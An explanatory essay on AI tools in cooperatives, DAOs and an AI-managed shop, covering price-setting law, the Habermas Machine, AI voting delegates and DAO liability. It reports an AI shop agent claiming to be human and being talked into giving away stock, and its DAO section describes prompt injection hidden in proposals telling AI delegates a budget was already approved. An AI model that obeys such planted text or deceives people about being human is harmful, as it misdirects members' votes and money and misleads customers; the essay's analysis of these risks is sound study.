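Suppose ten freelance designers in one city each offer the same package, a logo with a set of stationery. When they compete, they charge about €2,000 and sell 60 packages a month between them, for €120,000. They then join a guild whose AI coordinator reads all their past quotes, including the ones clients turned down, and recommends €2,400. Everyone follows the recommendation. Eight clients drop out and the other 52 pay €124,800. The designers earn €4,800 more for less work, while each remaining client pays €400 extra.

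American law would probably treat this as price-fixing, and European law has a similar prohibition. The designers' freedom to ignore the figure helps them only a little. In 1975 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers in Virginia, where a lawyer who habitually charged less risked professional discipline. The guild has no such penalty, but its coordinator could easily create one by sending more jobs to members who follow its recommendations. The order against Greystar bars the company from using pricing products that offer economic incentives to accept their recommendations, so a cautious guild would keep its price recommendations separate from its job assignments.

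A less risky tool would advise each designer separately, using her own records and the prices that competitors advertise publicly. The guild might also publish broad averages from more than a year ago. The designers would benefit less from this, since much of their gain came from no longer undercutting each other.

In Europe, if six of the ten earned at least half of their income from one publisher, those six could openly negotiate a minimum fee with it. The coordinator could prepare their figures.

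The ten could instead form a single firm, a cooperative that signs the contracts, sends the invoices and pays its members. A firm may normally set its own prices, with or without AI, because it isn't agreeing them with a competitor. But the members must actually combine their businesses. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees while keeping separate practices. It contrasted them with partners who pool their capital and share the risk of loss. If a client fails to pay the designers' firm €2,400, each of the ten should be €240 worse off. If each kept her own clients and used the firm only to agree on fees, a court could still treat them as ten competitors. A firm that combined ten of a city's thousand designers wouldn't threaten competition, but one that combined ten of a region's twelve medical illustrators could violate merger law.

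A jointly owned firm would also shield the designers from liability, but they would lose much of their independence. They would have to agree on how to divide €124,800 between a sought-after designer and a beginner, and Hansmann expects this sort of decision to cause conflict when owners differ. The best-known designer might well not join.

Coase observed in 1937 that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same transaction inside a firm, which can make firms larger than they would otherwise be. His examples were sales taxes, quotas and price controls, and competition law has the same effect on these ten designers. Easier coordination may help them work independently, but if they want one AI system to set their fees, the law gives them a strong reason to become a firm.

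## An AI mediator that drafts what members can agree on

If the ten designers did form a firm, an AI mediator could draft a rule for dividing its income, and the designers would accept or reject the draft. The best-tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions. No cooperative or union is known to let such a system write the text its members vote on.

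### How the Habermas Machine works

The name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A group usually has five people, who spend about 15 minutes on each question. Each person first writes a short opinion in private. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16. Software then counts the predicted rankings as ballots and picks the winning statement.

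It counts them by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and keeps near-identical ones from splitting the vote. This matters when one model writes all the candidates. If ten drafts proposed slightly different versions of Sunday opening at the bakery and one proposed staying closed, a simple count of first choices might let "stay closed" win even though most members wanted to open.

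The system runs this simulated election several times to produce a few winning drafts. The participants rank these, and each writes a criticism of the top-ranked draft. The first model uses the criticisms to write new candidates, the second predicts the rankings again, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The cycle could continue, but in the experiments it stopped there. The participants vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election, and they never talk to one another.

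### An eight-point rise in agreement

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants still preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the mediators were amateurs and nobody could criticise their drafts, so a professional who could ask follow-up questions might well do better than the AI. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no difference between the two in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

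Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, the average score rose by about eight points. The same rise would occur if one group in five moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split and the others didn't change. Agreement didn't rise among another 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It did seem to rise when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, so the benefit may come from private mediation and not from AI in particular.

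For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed the same nine questions in small groups. They heard no expert testimony, which real assemblies normally include. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only these 200 were.

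No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The system was based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and newer models might do better or worse. In the original tests, the specially trained Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that had only been given a prompt.

### Critics and successors

Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. This objection is stronger for a national debate, which can stay open for years, than for a cooperative that has to answer its landlord within days. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Agora*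 (2026) presents a system closer to that aim, which uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus instead of writing it for them.

Another successor instead lets people stay away. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews her, records her views and joins debates in her absence. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank them. A baker with no time for meetings would still be represented, but perhaps not accurately. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions.

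Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through a site-hosted agent ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some probably never looked. Another reason for caution is that groups of language models showed about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies, according to *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026). If agents also cast binding votes, as AI delegates in some blockchain organisations do, these errors affect decisions directly.

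### Trials in cooperatives and unions

The Mondragon group was an early candidate for AI-assisted discussion. DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies, planned to try randomly selected assemblies in Mondragon's cooperatives in 2025, along with AI tools that summarise views and look for common ground (*Introducing tech-enhanced deliberation to cooperative decision making and governance*). The foundation's *Shifting Power and Scaling Deliberation* confirms that the collaboration began that year, but no results seem to have appeared.

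A smaller study concerns five cooperatives in Austria and South Tyrol, each with more than 100 members who run family businesses or work for themselves. In *Can AI Counter Degeneration in Large Cooperatives?*, Meyer planned to hold online discussions from mid-April 2026, have AI transcribe and summarise them, and take the results to each board. Interviews due in January 2027 should show whether this changed anything. Strong Austrian dialects are one difficulty, because the summary may leave out members whose speech the software transcribes wrongly. The cooperatives also have trouble getting members to attend. A manager at one of them said that its two most influential members, who are also the most active, usually get what they want.

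Unions have used AI for purposes other than mediating between members who disagree, such as dealing with employers and training their own people. Dillon (2026), in *AI on the Union Side*, names grievance tracking, a national database of contracts and a chatbot that answers questions about the contracts as the most useful applications at an American utility workers' union. In Britain, the TUC's *How are unions using AI?* describes a tool that representatives of the civil servants' union PCS can use to practise workplace conversations.

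### Three bakers and a machine

A mediator cannot always stay neutral by following the members, because their votes sometimes do not produce a position that anyone could follow.

Three bakers, Ana, Ben and Carla, are considering a machine that divides dough. All three accept that they should buy it if and only if they can afford it and it is safe.

| | We can afford the machine | It is safe | Buy it |
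|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each baker's are consistent. Two of the three think the bakery can afford the machine and two think it is safe, yet two vote against buying it. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of views, treats all members alike, and decides each proposition only from the votes on it, using the same method every time.

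An AI mediator therefore needs a rule before it can draft anything. If it counts votes on the two reasons, its draft will say the bakery should buy the machine, and Ben and Carla will object. If it counts votes on the purchase, its draft will say the bakery should not buy the machine, but it can't give a reason that a majority accepts. A more capable model would have the same problem, because even if it understood all three bakers perfectly, it would still have to choose which votes to count.

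The choice affects what kind of mistake the bakery makes. If each baker has a 70% chance of being right about the price and a separate 70% chance of being right about safety, the two rules lead to these results:

| Chance that the bakery buys | Count votes on the reasons | Count votes on the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that is affordable and safe | 61% | 49% |
| A machine that is affordable but unsafe | 17% | 11% |

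Counting votes on the reasons makes the bakery less likely to miss a good machine but more likely to buy a dangerous one. The members should decide which mistake is worse and write their answer into the mediator's mandate before they know which machine is on offer. They could also have an engineer settle whether the machine is safe, and then the three would disagree only about money.

Combining people's judgements often works well on a single question of fact. List, interviewed by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, recalls a study of multiple-choice exams in which an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer did much better than the average real student. Combining judgements works less well when the answers to several questions have to be consistent with each other.

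The Habermas Machine has participants rank whole statements, so Ben and Carla would probably both rank a refusal above a purchase, and the refusal would win. But if the mediator asked about the price this week and about safety the next, a majority would approve each, and the purchase might seem already decided. Ben could then protect himself by pretending that the bakery can't afford the machine, which would reverse the majority on price and block the purchase. The follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), concedes that the system assumes sincere opinions and that people may learn to manipulate it with practice.

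An earlier version of the mediator could pick either the statement with the highest total predicted approval or the one that the least satisfied person would mind least. On Sunday opening, a rule that protects the least satisfied baker would favour the three parents, while a majority vote would favour the other five. The second model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English. Their simulated votes would then be wrong even if the software counted every ballot equally.

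### Drafts that offend nobody

A statement that everyone can accept may be too vague to be useful. "We value both family time and the bakery's future" would get eight votes but wouldn't help the members decide what to do about Sundays. Tessler and colleagues found that the system's statements were informative in groups of five, but acknowledge that it might produce short, bland ones for large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results ten at a time. Members could check the statement at every stage, but an idea held by one person in each group could disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people share it.

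Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, to test how much is lost when statements are bland. They used ten debates, with two AI models as judges. The judges gave the website's method 2.2 and 1.5 out of five for how easily someone could act on the statement, and gave a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements represent the participants less well, but the judges disagreed sharply about this. When comparing the specific statement with a plain draft from the participants' point of view, one judge chose the specific version 26% of the time and the other 87%. The study covered only ten debates and had no human judges, so it can't settle which judge was right.

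The remedy is probably to ask the mediator for a draft that states what the group agrees on and then lists what it still disputes, with a proposed sum, date and person responsible for each item. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026) tested an AI assistant that made participants' contributions more specific in this way. Most participants approved of the changes, though a third remained sceptical. At the bakery, "open on the first Sunday of each month until June, with volunteers only" might get fewer votes than a sentence about values, but the members would know what they had agreed to.

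### Minorities in the draft

The evidence on minority views seems contradictory. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that the models' summaries consistently under-represented minority views.

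The 18 models summarised many opinions at once, without a simulated election or a round of criticism, whereas the Habermas Machine worked with five people who could object. This suggests that, in a cooperative, the chance to criticise a draft helps minorities more than an instruction to be fair. A cooperative that pasted its members' emails into a chatbot would be closer to the test of the 18 models, which had less reassuring results.

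A minority position can lose supporters even when the text is fair. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the share of statements leaning towards the majority caused the shift. Still, a cooperative should let any member attach a dissent in her own words, which the mediator may not edit or shorten.

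### Whoever writes the instructions

The person who sets a mediator's prompt can influence every draft without attending a meeting, and may do so by accident. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to push the texts in a particular direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

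Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains users' posts. When Grok explained 39 posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of its claims backed the post, compared with a majority for 39 posts that opposed abortion. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's four guidelines, which told Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no statistically significant bias. The guideline does not mention abortion, so a member who read the prompt might not have noticed the problem.

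Small biases can also grow when people keep influencing one another through the same AI. In a simplified model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, each person's opinion is a mixture of her original view, with weight λ, and what she hears from others. The AI keeps a share *m* of each opinion it passes on and replaces the rest with its own position. If everyone has the same λ and people influence each other equally, the eventual shift in average opinion is the AI's one-time bias multiplied by

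(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

If λ is 0.3 and *m* is 0.8, this factor is about 1.6. A mediator that shifted the bakers' average support for Sunday opening by four points in one round of messages would eventually shift it by a little over six. The model assumes that all communication goes through the AI. Members who also talk to each other at work would hear some opinions unaltered, which is another reason to keep direct links between members even though an intermediary makes them unnecessary.

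The Habermas Machine's own tests are more encouraging. In the citizens' assembly, groups whose statements leaned more towards one side were not significantly more likely to move towards that side. But this was one system, run by researchers with no stake in the answers, whereas a cooperative manager who writes the prompt may badly want a pay rise or a new shop.

Members can defend themselves by publishing the full prompt and making any change to it a reserved decision. The example of X suggests that reading the prompt isn't enough, so they should also test the mediator. They could give it the same eight opinions with the sides reversed, so that the five bakers who supported Sunday opening now oppose it, and see whether the draft reverses too. They could also run the original opinions through a model from another supplier and check the points where the two drafts differ, though a difference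 would not show which draft was biased.

### AI suggests, members decide

The most cautious design lets an AI mediator suggest, summarise and redraft, but not decide anything. Only people can adopt a text, through a body such as an assembly or an elected board. Tessler and colleagues recommend much the same in their 2026 paper, where the AI's drafts are proposals that participants may criticise, approve or reject. This arrangement keeps the legal position simple, because a draft has no force until members vote to adopt it.

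But it leaves the mediator in control of the agenda. If it offers the bakers two versions of Sunday opening, they can reject both, but they may never see the option of staying closed on Sundays and opening earlier on Saturdays. Inferencebot's list of three options for running code put members of the Inference Cooperative in a similar position. It would help if the rules let any two members put their own text on the ballot next to the AI's and always included "change nothing" as an option.

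That rule works only if two members with the same idea can find each other. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, which protects shy people from pressure and lets them say what they think. But it also keeps Ben from hearing why Carla thinks the machine is safe. If they had talked, he might have changed his mind, or she might have changed hers about the price. A cooperative could collect opinions privately and then have the members discuss the draft in person before they vote.

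## Blockchain organisations with AI voting delegates

Some decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have let AI agents cast votes, including votes on real money, whereas an AI mediator only drafts a text for people to vote on. DAOs are a natural place to try this because they vote online and often, and most eligible voters don't take part.

### How a DAO decides

A DAO keeps its money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out only under the conditions written into its code. Members vote with tokens, which anyone can usually buy. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Somebody submits a proposal, people discuss it in an online forum, and token holders vote. The proposal passes if enough tokens are used to vote (the quorum) and enough of those votes are in favour. The smart contract then carries out the decision, sometimes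 after a waiting period in which members can object or leave. Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, requires at least seven days of discussion and then holds a trial vote before the binding one, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*.

Holders who lack the time can delegate, which means lending their voting power to someone else while keeping the tokens.

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and a quorum of 3%, and a developer asks it for $50,000. If 160,000 tokens vote for the payment and 150,000 vote against, the proposal passes with the support of 1.6% of all tokens, and the contract pays the developer without a treasurer's signature. This protects the DAO from a dishonest treasurer, but it also means that no treasurer can catch a mistake. In 2016 an attacker used a bug to take a large sum from an early fund called The DAO. *DAO-enabled decentralized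 physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the Ethereum community moved to a version of the blockchain that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one. The community would be unlikely to do the same for a small DAO.

### One token, one vote

Each of the eight bakers has one vote, however much money they have put in. In most DAOs, anyone who buys more than half the tokens can win every vote without doing any work for the organisation, so a typical DAO is closer to a company with shareholders than to a cooperative. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes voting by tokens as inherently plutocratic.

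Some DAOs soften the rule by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so that 10,000 tokens carry 100 votes. But a holder who splits those tokens among 100 accounts gets ten votes from each, or 1,000 in total. The DAO therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person, which a cooperative does by keeping a register of members.

Turnout in DAO votes is low, and Capponi and colleagues cite research showing that often well under 10% of eligible members vote. In their own data on eight large DAOs, the median proposal drew 145 voters. Ric Shreves' *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* puts average turnout in most DAOs below 10–20% and reports that fewer than 1% of holders often control 90% of the voting power. Shreves adds that if only 15% of tokens vote, an attacker typically needs about 7.65% of the supply to control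 the outcome. That is true if the attacker buys tokens from people who already vote, but an attacker who bought from holders who never vote would need just over 15% to outvote everybody else.

Low turnout in a single vote may also make DAO members seem more apathetic than they are. Ballandies and colleagues note that about 45% of Swiss voters take part in a typical referendum, but 80–90% vote at least once in four years. Nobody has shown that DAO members behave the same way.

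### How an AI delegate votes

The best-documented deployment took place at Arbitrum DAO, where a project called Event Horizon gave each participant an AI agent. Event Horizon's *The mission* describes the procedure. A member spends less than two minutes answering questions about what she wants. She might say that she favours grants to small developers and dislikes paying for conferences. When a proposal comes up, her agent reads it along with the forum discussion, chooses an option and records its reasons. She can preview the vote and change it. If she does nothing, the agent votes, and it continues to represent her until she tells it otherwise.

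Arbitrum's members originally agreed to a plan to give people with small holdings a reason to take part. In September 2024 they lent Event Horizon the votes of 7 million treasury tokens for a year. Shreves gives the target as 2,625 participants, but for six months only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. Event Horizon concluded that reading proposals and forum arguments was too much unpaid work, and introduced the AI agents. By its own count, participation rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. Shreves counts 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal, and more than 200 agents at the peak.

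Each participant's vote represented about 43,000 tokens, so somebody who owned 1,000 had about 43 times her usual influence. But the pool "votes as one", as krst, Sinkas and Manugotsuka of the research firm L2BEAT noted. If 80 agents were for a proposal and 70 against, all 7 million tokens would be cast for it, including the share that represented the 70.

L2BEAT, which also votes in the DAO, thought the agents were worth trying but objected that nobody had approved the change. In May 2025 it proposed letting members choose between leaving the 7 million votes in place, cutting them to 100,000 and closing the project. Members chose the cut to 100,000, and the other 6.9 million tokens went back to the treasury, according to *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. One delegate who voted for the cut was enthusiastic about AI agents but complained that the DAO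 had never set measurable goals. Shreves reports that the remaining delegation lapsed around September.

This case is encouraging for collective ownership because the owners noticed that an AI intermediary had outgrown its mandate and took its power away within weeks of the formal proposal. It helped that Event Horizon never held the tokens. A separate group of keyholders held them for the DAO and could also veto the pool's votes. A cooperative could copy this by not giving its AI manager control of its bank account.

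Before the vote, Event Horizon had offered to make its pool abstain from contentious decisions that the pool was likely to settle. That would have made the experiment safer, but it would also have withheld the members' votes when they were most likely to affect the outcome.

### One agent for everybody

Cybergov, on the Polkadot blockchain, uses three AI models to produce a single vote for the whole community rather than to represent particular members. One model prioritises long-term growth, another the health of the treasury and developer activity, and the third security and decentralisation, according to *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, developer Karim's application for delegated votes. The system votes yes or no only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains.

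The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, lent the system votes, which the system began casting in 2025. *Cybergov V0* explains how outsiders can check the system's work. The models run on public servers, and the system publishes their inputs, outputs and reasons. It also records a digital fingerprint of those files with each vote, so anyone can detect later changes. People who think a vote is wrong can publicly ask for another. These checks don't show whether the votes are good, and Karim wrote that he was curious to find out. In December 2025 the foundation announced that the current round of its delegation programme would be the last for now, according to Blockchain.News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (2025).

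A promotional post by the company behind the AI delegate DeGov, *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, lists ENS DAO, which manages a naming system for Ethereum, as a live user. House of Stake, which governs the NEAR blockchain, plans to introduce AI delegates in a later phase.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes an "Agentic DAO", not yet built, in which AI agents vote in their own right. Their voting power might depend on how much computing power they contribute, how many tokens they hold or what reputation they have earned. These agents would not be delegates, because they would not be voting on any person's behalf. If they held most of the votes, the people involved would lose the final say and would no longer own the organisation in any useful sense.

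### Do the votes match what members want?

No deployment seems to have measured how accurately AI delegates match their users' preferences. Event Horizon asked whether people would prefer 10 humans voting by hand or 10,000 agents that matched their users' preferences with 90% accuracy, but the 90% was hypothetical.

Even 90% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose 150 members voting by hand would reject a proposal by 80 to 70. Agents with 90% accuracy would get 15 of those votes wrong. If the errors fell at random, about eight would come from the "no" side and seven from the "yes" side, and the proposal would still fail. If all 15 errors turned "no" votes into "yes" votes, the proposal would pass by 85 to 65. An agent's accuracy therefore matters less than whether its mistakes lean the same way as other agents' mistakes.

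In the largest test of AI voting, Capponi and colleagues ran one agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and measured how often it picked the winning option. It did so 92.5% of the time, while regular human voters were on the winning side 76.6% of the time. But most of the outcomes were easy to predict, because the winning option typically got 99% of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winning option got no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent picked it only 54% of the time. The agent used GPT-4o mini, which is now old, so a newer model might do better. GPT-4o mini may also have learned some of the results in training.

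The agent also had instructions to choose whatever would most help the organisation grow in the long term. It would therefore have been a poor delegate for a member who wanted higher payouts now, however well it predicted the results. On the contested proposals, an average of 67% of individual voters agreed with the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. The agent agreed more with small holders than with large ones, so it might have matched the results more often if each person had had one vote.

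Low and colleagues cite a stricter-sounding standard from earlier research, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person taking part. But nearly any agent would meet this standard in a lopsided vote, because one vote seldom changes the result. A DAO or cooperative could learn more by asking 100 randomly chosen members to vote by hand on a close question before they see their agents' choices. It could then publish how many votes matched and which way the mismatches leaned.

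### Proposals written for the agents

People who ask a DAO for money write the text that its AI delegates read, so they have a strong reason to try prompt injection. A proposal might include a line, in small or invisible type, telling AI reviewers that an earlier vote had already approved the budget. Karim admitted that some proposals might try this but had not decided what to do about it. Cybergov does abstain if a proposal relies heavily on outside links, because their contents could change after the vote. Event Horizon's agents also read the forum, so an attacker could reach them by posting a comment there.

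Applicants can also influence the agents without hiding anything. Cybergov's code is public, and its developer thinks a qualified engineer could get a copy running in about three hours. An applicant could then test drafts in private until two of the three models voted yes. Publishing the prompt lets members check an AI delegate, but applicants can also use it to test their proposals. People should probably review large payments themselves, whatever the delegates decide.

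Saxemberg, another applicant to the Polkadot programme, proposed in *Decentralized Voices* that a guild of people could turn the AI's vote into an abstention but not reverse it. This would let the guild stop a harmful vote without letting it use the AI's voting power for its own projects.

### A hundred agents, one mistake

Karim justified using three models with a classic argument about juries. If each model is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 151 is almost never wrong. But models that share training data or read the same summary do not err independently. Suppose there is a probability *r* that all of them give the same answer, right or wrong, and that they otherwise judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is then

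0.7*r* + (1 − *r*)*M*

where *M* is the chance that an independent majority would be right. If *r* is 0.5, three models are right 74% of the time and 151 are right 85% of the time. Adding more can't raise the figure above 85%, because the shared mistakes remain.

Cybergov's three models have different priorities, which should lower *r*. But another model first cleans up and annotates each proposal for all three, so if it leaves out half of the budget, all three will judge the wrong budget.

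Giving every member her own agent may not solve the problem either. On Habermolt, a debate website where AI agents speak for absent users, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. Opinions from agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Few of the opinions came from interviews, and agents that word their opinions similarly may still vote differently, but the results suggest that using agents from different suppliers does not replace asking members what they think about each question.

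One of Event Horizon's summaries may be an example. It groups 78 votes for an events proposal under much the same reason, that the proposal would strengthen the community and encourage sustainable growth. All 78 members may have believed this, but it's also the sort of thing a language model writes when it has little information about the person it represents.

### When nobody checks

Members can override their agents, but like most of Habermolt's users, they may not bother. When a Habermolt user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only future debates, so the more debates the agent has joined, the more old mistakes she has to find and fix by hand. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, warn that if people never come back, the agent stops representing them and instead reflects the company that built its model. They emailed each user the position she was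 most likely to disagree with, but still struggled to get people to return.

Human delegates are not always attentive either. House of Stake found that some of its delegates had accumulated substantial voting power but hardly voted. An AI delegate would at least read every proposal. But it also keeps voting, with reasons, for a member who lost interest a year ago, so the voting record doesn't show that loss of interest the way it shows a human delegate's missed votes.

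This undermines the quorum, which is meant to show that enough people cared about a decision. Agents can satisfy it without anyone having read the proposal. The delegate firm Areta voted to cut Event Horizon's share at Arbitrum but worried that removing it would make quorum harder to reach. A better rule would count towards the quorum only votes that a person had cast or confirmed, and would end each AI delegation after, say, six months unless the member renewed it. Reported turnout would fall, but members would know how many of them were still involved.

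### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

Members who leave everything to an agent could still owe money for what the DAO does. Many DAOs began without registering as a legal entity, which their founders sometimes saw as an advantage.

Ooki DAO is the best-known example. An American company, bZeroX, ran software that let people trade digital assets with borrowed money. In 2021 it handed control to the DAO, and one of its founders told the community that this would prepare the business for new regulation. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The regulator argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association and that its members were the people who had voted with their tokens. Because the DAO had no address, the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the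 DAO's website and a post in its forum.

A federal judge in California agreed that the DAO could be sued. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The order did not require individual voters to pay. In the settlement, however, the regulator had held the two founders responsible for the DAO's violations because they were voting members. One of the regulator's commissioners dissented, partly because making people liable for voting would discourage them from taking part.

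Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help run Ethereum and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, let most of the case proceed. He ruled that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido DAO was a general partnership. State law recognises a general partnership whenever people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to form one. Three of the investment firms could be partners because they had allegedly taken part in running the DAO. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about its role.

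Neither ruling establishes that every token holder is liable. The first was made without a trial, and the second decided only that Samuels had a plausible case. But the risk is serious, because each partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts. If ten people run an unregistered DAO that owes a customer $100,000 and has an empty treasury, the customer can collect the full amount from the only member who owns a house. That member may then ask the other nine for $10,000 each, if she can identify them.

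AI delegates could make this worse. The regulator in the Ooki case based membership on voting, and Chhabria considered how much each investor had participated. A holder who never voted could fairly argue that she was only a passive investor. That argument would be much weaker if her AI agent had voted 200 times in her name, with written reasons. The agent could not be the partner in her place, because the law does not treat it as a separate person. A court might decide that votes she never read do not count as participation, but she could not rely on that.

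### Legal forms that protect members

Registration largely solves the problem. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and Tennessee and Utah have passed their own laws. Since July 2024 Wyoming has also offered a form called the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, adopted this form in 2025. The association may run a business but may not pay out its profits as dividends. Its members have the final say but no ordinary right to the surplus, rather like the members of the Inference Cooperative.

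An incorporated cooperative offers both and protects its members from its debts. Colorado's limited cooperative association is more flexible and can admit outside investors. Opolis, which provides payroll and benefits to independent workers and issues its own tokens, organised its member body in this form. A draft law in Argentina would add a type of company that resembles a DAO.

None of these forms protects a member from claims over her own wrongdoing or from debts the group ran up before it registered. They all require someone to file reports, pay taxes and receive court papers. A cooperative must also know who its members are, which rules out the anonymity that attracts some people to DAOs. A group that wants AI delegates would find a membership register useful anyway, since it is the simplest way to make sure that 150 agents represent 150 people.

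## A shop managed by AI: Andon Market

At Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, and hires and schedules the staff. AI delegates in DAOs, by contrast, only vote on other people's proposals. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. It isn't a cooperative, and its employees have neither a vote nor a share. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in the startup, lists a team of ten. The shop matters to cooperatives because no cooperative is known to have delegated so much to an AI system, and because Luna's decisions affect real employees.

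### From vending machines to a shop

Andon Labs began with much simpler businesses. In 2025 it worked with the AI company Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

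Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's vending agents used their tools well and managed small tasks, but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

Project Vend's second phase gave the agent a better model, inventory tools and a customer database, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal exploited the same weakness in late 2025 by persuading the agent running their office's vending machine to give away its stock. That business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

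By 2026 Andon Labs thought running vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to its launch announcement, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. A shop is harder to run, mainly because it has employees.

### What Luna may decide

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. Luna runs it by email and phone and can view still images from a security camera.

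Any profit from Andon Market would belong to Andon Labs, which can also replace Luna or switch it off. The shop's home page was therefore wrong to call the shop "AI-owned" and to give Luna's title as "Owner". According to NBC News, the founders opened Luna's bank account, gave it a list of priorities before the launch and still approve significant purchases.

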